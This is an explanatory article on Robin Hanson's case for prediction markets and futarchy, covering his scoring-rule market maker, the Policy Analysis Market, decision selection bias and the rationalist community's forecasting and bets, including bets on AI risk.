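# Robin Hanson's case for prediction markets and futarchy on Overcoming Bias

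## Idea futures and decision markets before the blog, 1988 to 2006

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has argued since 1988 that betting markets should supply many of the estimates that governments, journalists and scientists now take from experts. In November 2006 he started the blog Overcoming Bias, which became the main place where he made that case. In these markets, now usually called prediction markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Hanson's early name for them was idea futures, modeled on corn futures, because traders would be betting on the fate of a disputed idea.

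Hanson came to prediction markets from outside economics. His CV lists degrees in physics and the philosophy of science, then machine-learning research at Lockheed from 1984 and statistical research at NASA from 1989. In the Overcoming Bias post *My Best Idea* (2026), he recalls working on the side with Xanadu, a company trying to build something like the World Wide Web. Xanadu hoped to improve public debate by making criticism of any document easy to find. Around 1988 he began to doubt that this would be enough and started to write about betting.

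### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if it rains on Monday and nothing if it stays dry. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 40% should value the contract at 40 cents, because that is its average payout. If the market price is 32 cents, she expects to gain 8 cents on every contract she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 25% expects to gain by selling, which pushes the price down. The price settles when nobody who disagrees with it is willing to risk more money. Nobody has to decide beforehand who the experts are, because on average traders make money by moving the price towards the truth and lose money by moving it away.

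In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) described a way to issue such contracts without risk to the issuer. A bank sells a pair of coupons, "$10 if rain" and "$10 if not rain", for $10. Exactly one will pay $10, so the bank always holds the money it will owe. A buyer keeps the coupon he believes in and sells the other. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, the market's estimate of the chance of rain is 32%.

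That reading is an approximation, since the price also depends on how traders feel about risk and on what else they own. Hanson granted this but expected the distortion to be minor in most cases. It grows when bets are large relative to the traders' wealth, or when people who hold one opinion also tend to take more risks. He named one claim for which the method would fail, that technology will make everyone too rich to care about money. Few people would buy a contract that pays only if this happens, even if they believed it would.

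### The 1990 proposal

In the 1990 paper, Hanson argued that publications, grants and tenure in academic science depend on what other insiders think today. Academia therefore rewards people for being popular and telling a good story, and seldom rewards them later for having been right. He called peer review "just another popularity contest". Instead, he proposed a betting market on most disputed scientific questions. Journalists would report the odds as the current consensus, and colleagues would expect anyone who made a strong claim to back it with at least a token bet.

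Hanson illustrated the idea with Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. In a market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of one to four, claiming at least a 20% chance of vindication. His opponents would have had to accept that figure or bet money to lower it, because ridicule alone would not have changed it.

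Hanson also wanted the markets to pay for research, and he showed how with an invented story. A foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino, a very light particle. It spends millions subsidising a betting market on the answer, without choosing a team or a method. The market settles at about a 5% chance that the mass is above 0.1 electronvolts. A laboratory works out that two researchers could answer the question in three years for about $300,000. It does the work and keeps the result secret. The measurement puts the chance at 0.1% at most, while the market stands at 4%. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass until the price reaches 2.5%, then publishes and spends a few months persuading everyone else. It begins to sell once the price has dropped to 0.7%, and makes $400,000, which is $100,000 more than the research cost.

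The story works, but it requires a lot of capital. A $1 contract against a high mass costs the laboratory about 97 cents and later sells for about 99. To make $400,000 at that margin, the laboratory would have to buy roughly 16 million contracts for about $15 million, fifty times the research budget. Few scientific questions would attract a market that deep without a very large subsidy. Hanson did see another danger, that the laboratory might fail to convince anyone and have to choose between selling at a loss and holding the contracts for years.

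Most of the paper consists of replies to more than thirty objections. One objection is that scientific questions take too long to settle for betting to work. Hanson answered that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds without counting on living to ninety, because they can sell at any time. He estimated that the price of a bet on a question that takes ten years to settle would fluctuate about as much from day to day as a stock price. For questions that take much longer, he conceded that little new information arrives each year, so the reward for being right early may be tiny, and that a stubborn trader could keep the price wrong until the others gave up. He hoped that conditional bets would tie the big questions to smaller ones that researchers could settle sooner.

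Hanson argued that the rich would not dominate a market as they would a poll in which money bought votes, because anyone who uses wealth to move a price must risk losing it. He had more trouble with moral hazard, the chance that a bet gives someone a reason to do harm. For example, someone who bet on how long a person would live might kill that person to win. Hanson thought this mattered less for facts of nature, which no trader can change, though he could imagine someone blowing up an accelerator to stop a result from coming out. He would have limited stakes in advance only on the rare claims where the danger looked high. He noted that the law already lets people bet against a drug company's shares, even though one of them might poison its products.

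These replies show that the scheme is not obviously unworkable, and Hanson claimed little more than that for them. He asked for further discussion and some small experiments. *Social Epistemology* published the paper in 1995 with responses from three professors. In the same issue, Hanson proposed a laboratory test that would compare a simple peer-review system with a subsidised market by having subjects solve a murder mystery.

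Before Hanson, the economist Edward Leamer published a similar proposal in 1986, which he called a "half-baked scheme". Hanson writes in the Overcoming Bias post *Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal* that he came across it a few years after his own paper. Leamer wanted journals to print the prices at which authors would buy and sell lottery tickets on decidable questions. Readers could trade at those prices, and a narrowing gap between them would indicate progress in the profession. But Leamer let authors withdraw their prices at any moment, and Hanson could not see what incentive they would then have to offer good ones. His own version relied on patrons who subsidise the market and researchers who expect to profit from it. Hanson's list *Idea Futures Publications* includes an even earlier related paper, published by W. Hofstee in 1984, that recast empirical research as betting.

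### First trials

Hanson helped set up a market inside Xanadu in 1990, and his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, describes it as the first internal corporate market. The Foresight Exchange followed on the web in 1994. Sean Morgan started it with a group of programmers in Calgary, and players could propose questions as well as bet on them. By the time of Hanson's web page *Idea Futures*, first posted in June 1996, the exchange had over 1,500 players and more than 200 questions, and had won the 1995 Golden Nica, an international award for web sites. Players bet with play money, and Hanson thought the odds were "often too optimistic" and expected real-money markets to do much better.

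The law was an obstacle to real-money markets. As far as Hanson knew, only Britain allowed betting on anything other than sport. In the United States, a market could seek approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures. Hanson complained that the commission required an expensive review and a physical trading pit, and that it saw no point in a market unless businesses needed it to offset existing risks, which ruled out markets that produced only information.

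### From questions to decisions

Until the mid-1990s, Hanson intended idea futures for the questions that pundits argue about. As a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology, he learned the standard way to value information, which is to compare the results of what you would do with it and without it. By this measure, a forecast that wouldn't change any choice has no value, however interesting the subject. This led him to decision markets, which estimate what will happen under each option open to a decision-maker. He first posted the idea on 25 April 1996, according to Overcoming Bias. He considers it his best idea, and also describes it as a simple combination of two old ones, that speculative markets gather information well and that information is worth most when it informs a particular decision. Applied to government, the idea became futarchy, in which voters set the goal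 and markets pick the policies.

The device that makes this possible is the called-off bet, which the parties cancel and refund unless a stated condition holds. Hanson, in the slides *Conditional Markets*, used the example of a government that is deciding whether to move troops and wants to know how the move would affect the risk of war. With some invented prices it works as follows:

| Contract | Price |
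|---|---|
| $1 if the troops move | 40 cents |
| $1 if the troops move and there is war | 8 cents |
| $1 if the troops stay | 60 cents |
| $1 if the troops stay and there is war | 18 cents |

Dividing 8 by 40 gives a 20% chance of war if the troops move, and dividing 18 by 60 gives a 30% chance if they stay. At these prices, war is ten percentage points less likely if the troops move.

A trader who thinks 20% is too low can bet on that figure without having an opinion about whether the troops will move. She buys one contract on "move and war" for 8 cents and a fifth of a contract on "stay" for 12 cents, for a total of 20 cents. If the troops stay, the fifth of a contract pays 20 cents and she gets her money back. If they move, she has in effect paid 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is war.

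Hanson had already mentioned bets on one claim given another in the 1990 paper. In 1996 he proposed making the condition a decision that someone with authority is about to make, and comparing the prices for the different options. The same slides pair the dismissal of a chief executive with the company's share price, and the choice of president with national income per head. They also list a flaw that critics later emphasized, decision selection bias, which is the difference between the outcome to expect given that an option is chosen and the outcome that choosing it would cause.

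### An automated trader with a capped loss

Betting markets often have too few traders, and decision markets make this problem worse. A market needs at least two people who want to trade the same contract at the same time, and Hanson's slides put the number of possible conditional bets at roughly the square of the number of events. Most of those markets would be empty. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everybody else knows that they know nothing about it. Nobody will take the other side of her bet, so her knowledge never reaches the price. Even in a busier market, cautious traders have reason to hold back, because traders can win only what others lose, and an offer to bet suggests that the person making it knows something.

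Statisticians already used scoring rules to get a forecast from one person. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability she gave to whatever then happened, and it is "proper" if an honest report earns the most on average. Under the logarithmic version, the payment rises with b ln(r), where r is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, ln is the natural logarithm, and b sets the size of the stakes. But a scoring rule gets a separate answer from each forecaster, and there is no good general way to merge those answers.

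Hanson's solution was to let everyone share a single scoring rule in turn. Anyone may replace the current forecast at any time and collect the scoring-rule payment for the new one, provided that she pays off the person who made the last forecast. Each user therefore gains or loses only on the change she made. Hanson (2007) showed in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that the payments in the middle cancel, so the sponsor's bill depends on the opening and final forecasts, not on how many people traded in between.

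To a user this looks like an automated trader that always quotes a price. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, wrote the logarithmic market scoring rule in the form that is easiest to program. Let q₁ to qₙ be the numbers of shares that traders hold in each of n possible outcomes, where a share pays $1 if its outcome occurs. Define

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

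A trader who changes the holdings pays the new value of C minus the old one. The price of outcome i at any moment is the rate at which C rises as qᵢ rises:

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

These prices always add up to 1, as probabilities should.

Suppose b is 100, there are two outcomes, "yes" and "no", and nobody has traded yet. Both prices are 50%, and C is 100 ln 2, or $69.31. A trader buys 100 "yes" shares. C rises to 100 ln(e + 1), or $131.33, so she pays $62.02, and the price of "yes" is now about 73%. If the answer is yes she collects $100 and has made about $38. The original scoring rule gives the same result, since 100 ln(0.73/0.50) is also about 38. Further purchases cost more and more per share:

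| "Yes" shares held | Traders have paid | Price of "yes" | Sponsor's loss if "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| 100 | $62 | 73% | $38 |
| 200 | $143 | 88% | $57 |
| 500 | $431 | 99.3% | $69 |

The sponsor's loss approaches $69.31 but never exceeds it. The sponsor owes qᵢ dollars if outcome i occurs and has taken in C(q) minus the starting value of C. Since C(q) is always larger than qᵢ, the loss is always smaller than the starting value, which is b ln n when all outcomes start at equal prices. The sponsor pays up to this amount for the information, and this subsidy makes betting worthwhile for a lone expert, who no longer needs to find an opponent.

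A larger b lets a well-informed trader bet more before the price reaches her own estimate, but it raises the sponsor's possible loss. With b at 1,000, the same 100 shares would move the price only to about 52.5%, and the sponsor could lose $693. The possible loss also depends on the opening price. If the sponsor opens "yes" at 10% and the event happens, the loss can reach b ln 10, which is $230 when b is 100.

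The logarithmic rule had two other properties that suited decision markets. First, one automated trader can cover every combination of a set of events at no greater maximum expected cost than separate traders for each event, although calculating the prices can take too much computation when there are many events. Second, a bet on whether war will follow if troops move doesn't change the estimated chance that they will move. Hanson proved that only the logarithmic rule has this second property when there are three or more possible states of the world.

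### The Policy Analysis Market

Hanson had a chance to apply these ideas from 2001 to 2003, when he was a principal architect of the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The market would have let people bet on developments in the Middle East. Its combinatorial design would have let traders price one event given another, much as in the example of war and troop movements.

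In 2003 the press and several senators learned of the project, and critics attacked DARPA for proposing "terrorism futures". According to the economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the agency dropped the plan because so small a programme was not worth the political capital needed to defend it. Tradesports, an offshore betting exchange, then listed a contract that would pay $100 if Admiral John Poindexter, the DARPA official at the centre of the row, lost his post by a set date. Wolfers and Zitzewitz noted the irony that a betting market was now giving the public the odds on his dismissal. The project closed before it could produce a record of forecasts, so its end is evidence about the politics of such markets but not about their accuracy. Hanson later titled an article about the project "A Thwarted Experiment".

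In a biographical note on Midas Oracle, a site about prediction markets, Hanson wrote that the affair buried him in media attention for a while and helped to "kickstart the prediction market industry". He is an interested party, and the publicity did not change the gambling laws that he had named in 2003 as probably the main barrier to real-money markets. He also says the affair tipped the decision on his tenure in his favour in 2005, because "my colleagues liked my being denounced by Senators". Tenure left him free to continue researching an unusually wide range of subjects and to write for a general audience. He began to blog at Overcoming Bias in November 2006, around the time he became a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

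## Futarchy on Overcoming Bias: the rule, the dispute over causation and the first trials

Hanson's main paper on futarchy had been public for six years when he started the blog in 2006, and it did not appear in a journal until 2013. In that paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) proposed that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact, while speculators bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. A proposal would become law when the markets clearly estimated that welfare would be higher with it than without it. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2023 that democracy combines people's values as well as their information, and that he wants to change only how it combines information.

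### The rule and its three assumptions

Hanson expects futarchy to appeal to anyone who accepts three assumptions: that democracies fail largely because they don't gather available information, that speculative markets are the best general institutions we know for gathering it, and that we can tell afterwards whether a nation is rich and happy or poor and miserable.

Hanson supports the first by pointing to the huge differences in growth between countries, including democracies. He argues that governments would adopt bad policies far less often if everyone knew the policies were bad. That is plausible, but a small group that gains from an import quota may defend it successfully even if everyone else knows it is bad.

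Hanson's evidence on markets consists of comparisons with other forecasts. Betting markets beat the major national polls 451 times out of 596 at predicting US presidential election results, and markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. But nobody was using those prices to choose the president or set the sales, so the comparisons are good evidence that markets can forecast but weaker evidence that using them to make decisions would work well.

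Hanson bases his measure of welfare on GDP and calls the improved version GDP+. A simple form would add up the square root of each social group's output, averaged over future years with a small annual discount. The square root favours poorer groups, since a rise in output from 100 to 200 adds 4.1 to the total, while a rise from 900 to 1,000 adds only 1.6. Representatives could also add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness to the measure.

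Called-off bets then give two prices for each proposal. Suppose GDP+ runs from 0 to 1 and a welfare asset pays that fraction of a share in an index fund. If traders value the asset at 0.62 conditional on the proposal passing and at 0.58 conditional on it failing, the proposal becomes law. Hanson wanted the gap to be clear and lasting, so in a corporate version of the rule, the highest offer to buy in one market would have to exceed the lowest offer to sell in the other for 90% of the final week.

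Hanson presented futarchy as an engineering project and aimed only to show that it deserved a prototype. He wrote that an engineer will happily work on a concept with a 5% chance of success if the payoff would be thirty times the cost of trying.

### Whether values and beliefs come apart

The economist Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, objected in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (Marginal Revolution, 2007) that values and beliefs can't "be so easily separated". He also thought democracy matters less for finding the best policies than for letting people express themselves and holding a society together. He would bet against futarchy succeeding on "anything but a very partial basis".

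Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he did not disagree. He accepted that governments have functions besides choosing policy, said he had never claimed that separating values from beliefs was easy, and also wanted small trials first. These are large concessions. Someone may oppose a trade deal because she expects it to eliminate jobs, or because she thinks a country should make its own steel. Under futarchy, speculators would estimate the effect on jobs, but representatives would have to write the preference for domestic steel into the measure of national welfare. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* allows the measure to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. But the more such actions representatives include, the more they are choosing policies again.

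The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, in a debate with Hanson on Overcoming Bias, raised the related worry that the legislature might define GDP+ badly and that this might do at least as much harm as the errors futarchy is meant to remove. When the writer Sunil Suri later asked whether a nation could agree on one value at all, Hanson answered in the Overcoming Bias post *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that consistent choices require a single scale under any system of government. Decision theory supports that claim, but it doesn't show that a legislature could write the scale down.

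Suri also cited Goodhart's law, that an indicator stops working once people aim at it. Hanson answered that democracy already has such an indicator, votes, and that politicians game it. His reply is fair, but a system that is better at raising its official measure will probably also be better at raising it without achieving what it is meant to track.

### Keep or dump the chief executive

Hanson's favourite small version of futarchy concerns whether a company should dismiss its chief executive. In the 2000 paper, an invented firm called OldTek has two markets in its shares. Trades in one go through only if the chief executive leaves by the end of the quarter, and trades in the other only if he stays. If the shares are clearly worth more without him, the board must dismiss him within the next quarter. Junior employees who think badly of him can trade anonymously. He may trade too, but only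 under his own name, so that others can allow for his motives.

*A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014), from the charity evaluator GiveWell, records a larger plan that Hanson had also described on the blog. With enough money, he would open such markets for every public company in the Fortune 500, in a country without legal restrictions on them. He guessed that getting them running would cost about $1 million. For comparison, he put the cost of the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, in which he led a team, at about $10 million a year.

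Whether to replace a chief executive is a good question for these markets because the decision is public and clearly defined and the share price reacts quickly. Hanson did not fear that executives would manipulate the markets, because their money would attract investors eager to bet against them. To test the markets, he would compare the share performance of companies that followed the prices with that of companies that went against them. This test would be weaker than an experiment, since boards that ignore good advice may also be worse at running companies in other ways. If the markets' advice proved sound, shareholders might eventually sue boards that ignored it.

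### Decision selection bias

Hanson's own example of this flaw, in the Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias*, also involves a chief executive. The firm wants to know what keeping him would cause, but the price may instead reflect what a decision to keep him would reveal. (In his reply to Suri he had said that there was "simply no need" to assess causation, which is hard to square with this.)

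For example, suppose OldTek's shares will be worth $100 if the chief executive goes. If he stays, traders think they are equally likely to be worth $60 or $130. The average is $95, so on the traders' information he should go. But suppose the board knows which value is correct and will keep him only if it is $130. Trades in the "stay" market then go through only when the shares are worth $130, so traders will pay up to $130 there. The prices favour keeping him, $130 to $100, although the traders think he should probably go.

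Hanson calls his version of this a worst case, and calculates that with most other patterns of outcomes the two prices still show which option is better. When a reader asked how anyone could know the firm's value under both options, Hanson agreed on Overcoming Bias that the model "assumes more knowledge than is plausible".

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight raised the problem much more forcefully, with an example in which market prices determine the choice. Two coins each have a market, where a contract pays $1 if the coin lands heads. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Twenty-four hours before the markets close, the organiser reveals which side it is.

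Traders should bid a contract on B up almost to $1, rather than the 59 cents that B's chance of being all heads would suggest. If B turns out to be all heads, the contract's price jumps to about $1, the organiser flips B and the contract pays. If B turns out to be all tails, the price collapses, the organiser flips A instead and everyone who bet on B gets a refund. A buyer who pays 80 cents therefore has a 59% chance of gaining 20 cents and otherwise loses nothing, and buying is still a good deal at 95 cents.

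Hanson's analysis adds a small chance, e, that the organiser ends up flipping the wrong coin. The fair price of B before the reveal is then

0.59(1 − e) / [0.59(1 − e) + 0.41e]

This is 99 cents if e is 1% and 93 cents if e is 10%. It falls to 59 cents only if e is 50%, when the choice of coin doesn't depend on what B is.

Bolton Bailey then ran the case as a real market. According to Dynomight, whom Hanson quotes in the Overcoming Bias post *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads, but everyone bid B far above A. By the close the prices were right, because traders had learned what B was. The market therefore chose the better coin, and only someone who had trusted the earlier prices would have been misled. The result confirms that real traders respond to the incentive, but because Dynomight designed the case to produce that result, it doesn't show how often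 real decisions resemble this case.

In Dynomight's second version, the markets can lead to the wrong choice. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the markets close at once, on a 2 the organiser reveals what B is, and on any other number nothing happens. The markets are therefore as likely to close before the reveal as after it. A contract on B is worth about 74 cents, still more than A's 60, so if the markets close before the reveal, the organiser flips B, the worse coin.

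Here the mistake amounts to only one percentage point, but the same arithmetic allows much larger ones. If B has a chance q of being all heads, its contract is worth 2q/(1 + q), which exceeds 60 cents whenever q is above about 43%, so a coin with a 43% chance of heads can beat one with a 60% chance.

### Hanson's answer, and markets that decide

Hanson accepts these calculations but replies that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. His advice is "Don't do that." When the moment of decision is uncertain, he would hold a separate market just before each possible moment, with a choice among coin A, coin B and waiting, so that no information can come out between the price and the choice. If the choice can wait until B's nature is known, waiting is worth about 84 cents, because B will be a sure winner 59%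 of the time and A will be available otherwise.

His other remedies, some of which he published in 2006, also aim to close the gap between what the price reflects and what the decision-maker knows. People with inside information should be free to trade. In the OldTek example, directors who knew the truth would move the "stay" price to $60 or $130, and either price would indicate the right decision. The organisation should announce the decision just before it makes it, so that traders needn't worry about a later decision based on information they haven't seen. It should measure prices over a short, known period, and pay extra for information just before that period to draw out whatever traders are still holding back. Or it can let the market decide, so that no official's private knowledge affects the decision.

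Some critics reply that letting the market decide doesn't remove the bias, because traders have private knowledge too. Take an invented proposal for a national stadium that everyone knows would lower welfare by 1 point. Welfare without it will be 60 if the economy is strong and 50 if it is weak, with equal chances. Suppose traders have come to believe that the market approves stadiums in 80% of strong years and 20% of weak ones. Approval is then a sign of a strong economy, and the contracts are worth

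- with the stadium: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 57
- without it: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52

The harmful stadium is ahead by 5 points. No trader has made a mistake, and anyone who bet based only on the stadium's effect would expect to lose money. The belief may also be self-confirming, since it helps decide which proposals pass.

The prices of 57 and 52 make sense only while traders can still learn something about the economy from approval. Once everyone knows that the economy is strong, the contracts are worth 59 with the stadium and 60 without it. If the contract without the stadium still trades at 52, a trader can buy it for less than it is worth. She gets a refund if the stadium passes, and makes a profit if her buying helps to defeat it. The belief should therefore collapse when traders share the same information. It is much more robust when each trader knows a little about the economy and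 much of that knowledge is not yet reflected in the price when the decision is made. But scattered knowledge is also the main reason to want a market. The objection therefore shows that a decision market can still go wrong, but not that it usually will. Hanson says that theory can go only so far here, and hopes to settle the matter with experiments.

### Random decisions

Randomness can separate the effect of a decision from whatever the decision reveals. In one version Hanson describes, an organisation commits to rolling two dice and, if both show a one, letting a coin flip decide the policy. Traders bet only on what will follow in that case. A decision made by coin flip reveals nothing, so the prices estimate what the policy would cause. The drawback is that the organisation must sometimes adopt a policy it thinks is bad.

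Hanson thinks occasionally withholding a good change does much less harm than imposing a bad one. He therefore suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept, and expects this to produce good estimates of what happens without a change. He admits that estimates of what happens with the change could still be biased.

One reader doubted even the first part and asked whether the bets would need to be conditional on the decision being random. The stadium example suggests that they would. Random rejections of 5% would add only a few strong years to the many weak years in which the stadium was rejected, raising the estimate without the stadium from 52 to about 52.3. If bets on rejection counted only when the rejection was random, the estimate would be 58, because those cases have the same mix of strong and weak years as the approvals. Comparing 58 with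 57 gives the stadium's true effect, a loss of 1 point. But only 2.5% of proposals would be rejected at random, and traders would get their money back the rest of the time, so few would do much research.

### Betting on tomorrow's price

Scott Alexander suggested a different fix in January 2026. His example, in *Mantic Monday* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is a market on how much the economy will grow under each party. He supposes a 25% chance that somebody strikes oil before the election, which would help both the economy and the Republicans.

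| | Chance | Growth under Democrats | Growth under Republicans | Chance that Republicans win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 10% | 7% | 90% |
| No oil | 75% | 5% | 2% | 50% |

The Democrats are better for growth by 3 points in either case. But a Republican victory is a sign of oil, so ordinary called-off bets would imply growth of 3.875% under Republicans and 5.3125% under Democrats. The gap is about 1.4 points, less than half the true effect.

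Alexander would add a second pair of markets, where people bet today on what the first pair's prices will be on the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil, and those prices will differ only by the effect of the parties. Today's bets should average over the two possibilities, giving 3.25% for Republicans and 6.25% for Democrats, which recovers the full 3-point difference. The method works because the second pair of bets pays out whoever wins, so bettors don't have to consider what a victory would reveal.

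He admits that it misses anything that affects the vote but isn't yet in the price on election eve. An extraordinary event might happen just after midnight. Or the economy might be growing in a way that statistics will only show later. Each voter would know only that he is doing well, and would vote Republican because of it. Alexander calls this second case "a stretch", but it is the same weakness as in the stadium example, and scattered private knowledge doesn't seem rare. His scheme also needs four markets where two would do, and it gives anyone with a large bet on the election-eve price a reason to manipulate that price.

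### Why few organisations have tried it

Hanson gives a political explanation for the lack of trials. He told the Boston Globe, in an article he quotes in the Overcoming Bias post *Heads In The Sand*, that accurate forecasts make managers and officials accountable in ways that many of them don't want. He was less sure in 2014, when GiveWell recorded that the reason for the reluctance was unclear and that people in power might dislike markets that spread privileged information and change views about who knows what.

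*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), by the forecasting group Samotsvety, offers a more mundane explanation: a market may cost a firm more than the better decisions it produces are worth. Hanson values information in the same way, so he can hardly reject the argument. Both explanations predict that firms will turn down prediction markets, so refusals alone can't show which is right. If managers shut down a cheap market that clearly improved decisions, that would be much stronger evidence for Hanson's explanation.

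The oldest real example of decision-conditional prices is in Hanson's own paper. From 1996, traders on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, could bet on each party's share of the presidential vote given the other party's nominee. Their prices implied that Bob Dole was a weak candidate against Bill Clinton and that some other Republican would always do better. But selection bias could produce the same pattern, because a rival would have won the nomination only if he had proved unexpectedly popular, and traders would have priced that in.

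Groups that run themselves on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, have shown the most interest in futarchy itself. Samotsvety count the DAO, an investment fund that launched and failed in 2016, among the most ambitious projects based on futarchy, and mention other attempts before and since. The DAO was a poor test because its members chose investments by voting and it collapsed after an attacker drained its money. When a reader of Overcoming Bias suggested putting hundreds or thousands of people under futarchy to see what broke, Hanson agreed but said that "such volunteers have yet to be found".

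In April 2026 Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that the last few years had finally brought some trials of futarchy, though he reported no results from them. He thinks the idea needs many such trials, each with different details. He also hopes to run laboratory experiments to look for a reliable way to turn a history of conditional prices into a decision.

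## Forecasting among rationalists and effective altruists, and its use for AI timelines

Few organisations have tried futarchy, but it became customary among the people around Hanson's blog to back strong claims with at least a token bet, as he had also proposed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote alongside Hanson on Overcoming Bias until 2009 and then moved to LessWrong, a new site open to many authors. The rationalists, the community that grew out of the two sites, try to reason with explicit probabilities. Many of them also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

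In Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, credited Hanson with changing his view of betting. Caplan wrote that he had thought betting was for fools until he met Hanson, and that he now thought "people who don't bet are knaves". One reader replied that someone can be confident of a claim and still refuse to bet on it because she dislikes risk.

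Hanson has asked why betting on claims is so rare outside these communities. In the Overcoming Bias post *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, he suggested that people in casual conversation mostly show off their wits and loyalties, and look odd if they care much whether a particular claim is true. Offering to bet shows that they do care. Rationalists tend to admire that, so betting probably does less harm to their social standing.

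### Bets on the end of the world

LessWrong's *Bets registry* lists a bet that Yudkowsky made in 2008, before the site opened. A commenter with the username Unknown paid him $10. Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the bet made sense for him only if he put the chance of that outcome at 1% or less.

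Anyone who bets that the world will end has to be paid in advance, because they couldn't collect afterwards. Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Yudkowsky. He paid $100 immediately and will get back $200, plus inflation, if AI with goals at odds with ours has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In effect, Caplan made a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky need not repay if the world ends. If Caplan could have earned 2% above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to $129, so the bet is good for him if he puts the chance of survival above 65%. But someone who would otherwise have to borrow at 6% above inflation would gain by taking Yudkowsky's side even if they saw no danger from AI.

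Hanson avoided this problem in a $3,000 bet with Joshua Fox. They linked the stake to the S&P 500 share index, so neither gives up investment returns while they wait. The bet is on whether the AIs that end up with most of the world's computing power will be emulations of human brains or built from scratch.

Some people bet mainly to make a public statement. *Betting*, on the effective altruists' EA Forum, notes that people use bets to signal how strongly they hold a view or to challenge a critic they think insincere. Greg Colbourn, who fears that AI may soon kill everyone, made a €10,000 bet on whether it will. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn wrote that a smaller sum would not have the same impact and that he had offered to go up to $250,000.

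### Tetlock's tournaments and Metaculus

Much of the community's interest in forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work developed separately from Hanson's. Tetlock asked people directly for probabilities and scored them once the outcomes were known. His Good Judgment Project competed in a tournament run from 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project found that a small share of volunteers, whom he named superforecasters, did consistently better than the rest. IARPA also funded two combinatorial markets between 2010 and 2015, DAGGRE and SciCast, and Hanson was a principal architect of both. Unlike a market, Tetlock's method identifies the good forecasters, so an organiser can put them in teams, give their answers more weight and ask for their reasons.

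In *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post about the forecasting site Metaculus, Scott Alexander called Hanson the acknowledged expert on trying to get institutions to adopt prediction markets and "generally failing". But he cited Tetlock's experiments as proof that crowds can forecast well. According to the EA Forum, the astrophysicist Anthony Aguirre founded Metaculus in November 2015 with Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright.

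Metaculus says in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it is "not a prediction market". Its users enter probabilities instead of staking money. Metaculus combines these probabilities into a single estimate that depends partly on when each person forecast, and it scores everyone when the question resolves. The company reports that this combined estimate beat 99.5% of entrants in Alexander's 2023 prediction contest.

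Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that awarding forecasters the probability they gave to the correct answer would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes that an event has an 80% chance would average 0.68 points by reporting 80% and 0.80 by reporting 100%. Metaculus instead uses proper scoring rules, as Hanson's automated trader does, but these rules are older than either. When Aguirre explained the site to Alexander in 2017, he compared it with Tetlock's project, which he thought had about fifty times as much money, and did not mention Hanson. He also thought that a site that merely combines forecasts had an advantage over a market because it can hide the crowd's estimate from newcomers, while a market always displays a price.

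Alexander later pointed out in his Astral Codex Ten column that someone who picks random numbers on Metaculus could gain points while making the crowd's estimate worse. On a real-money market, the same person would lose money, so people have reason to bet only when they know more than the price reflects. Aguirre defended Metaculus's slightly generous scoring, saying it encourages people to make more predictions, which makes the site more useful. This scoring clearly departs from Hanson's design, in which each user gains or loses only on the change she makes to the estimate.

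### Manifold

In a comment under his 2017 post, Alexander said he wanted a site where anyone could post a question and the winners' points would come from the losers. PredictionBook, where people recorded forecasts about their own lives, let anyone post a question, and Metaculus had something like the scoring he wanted.

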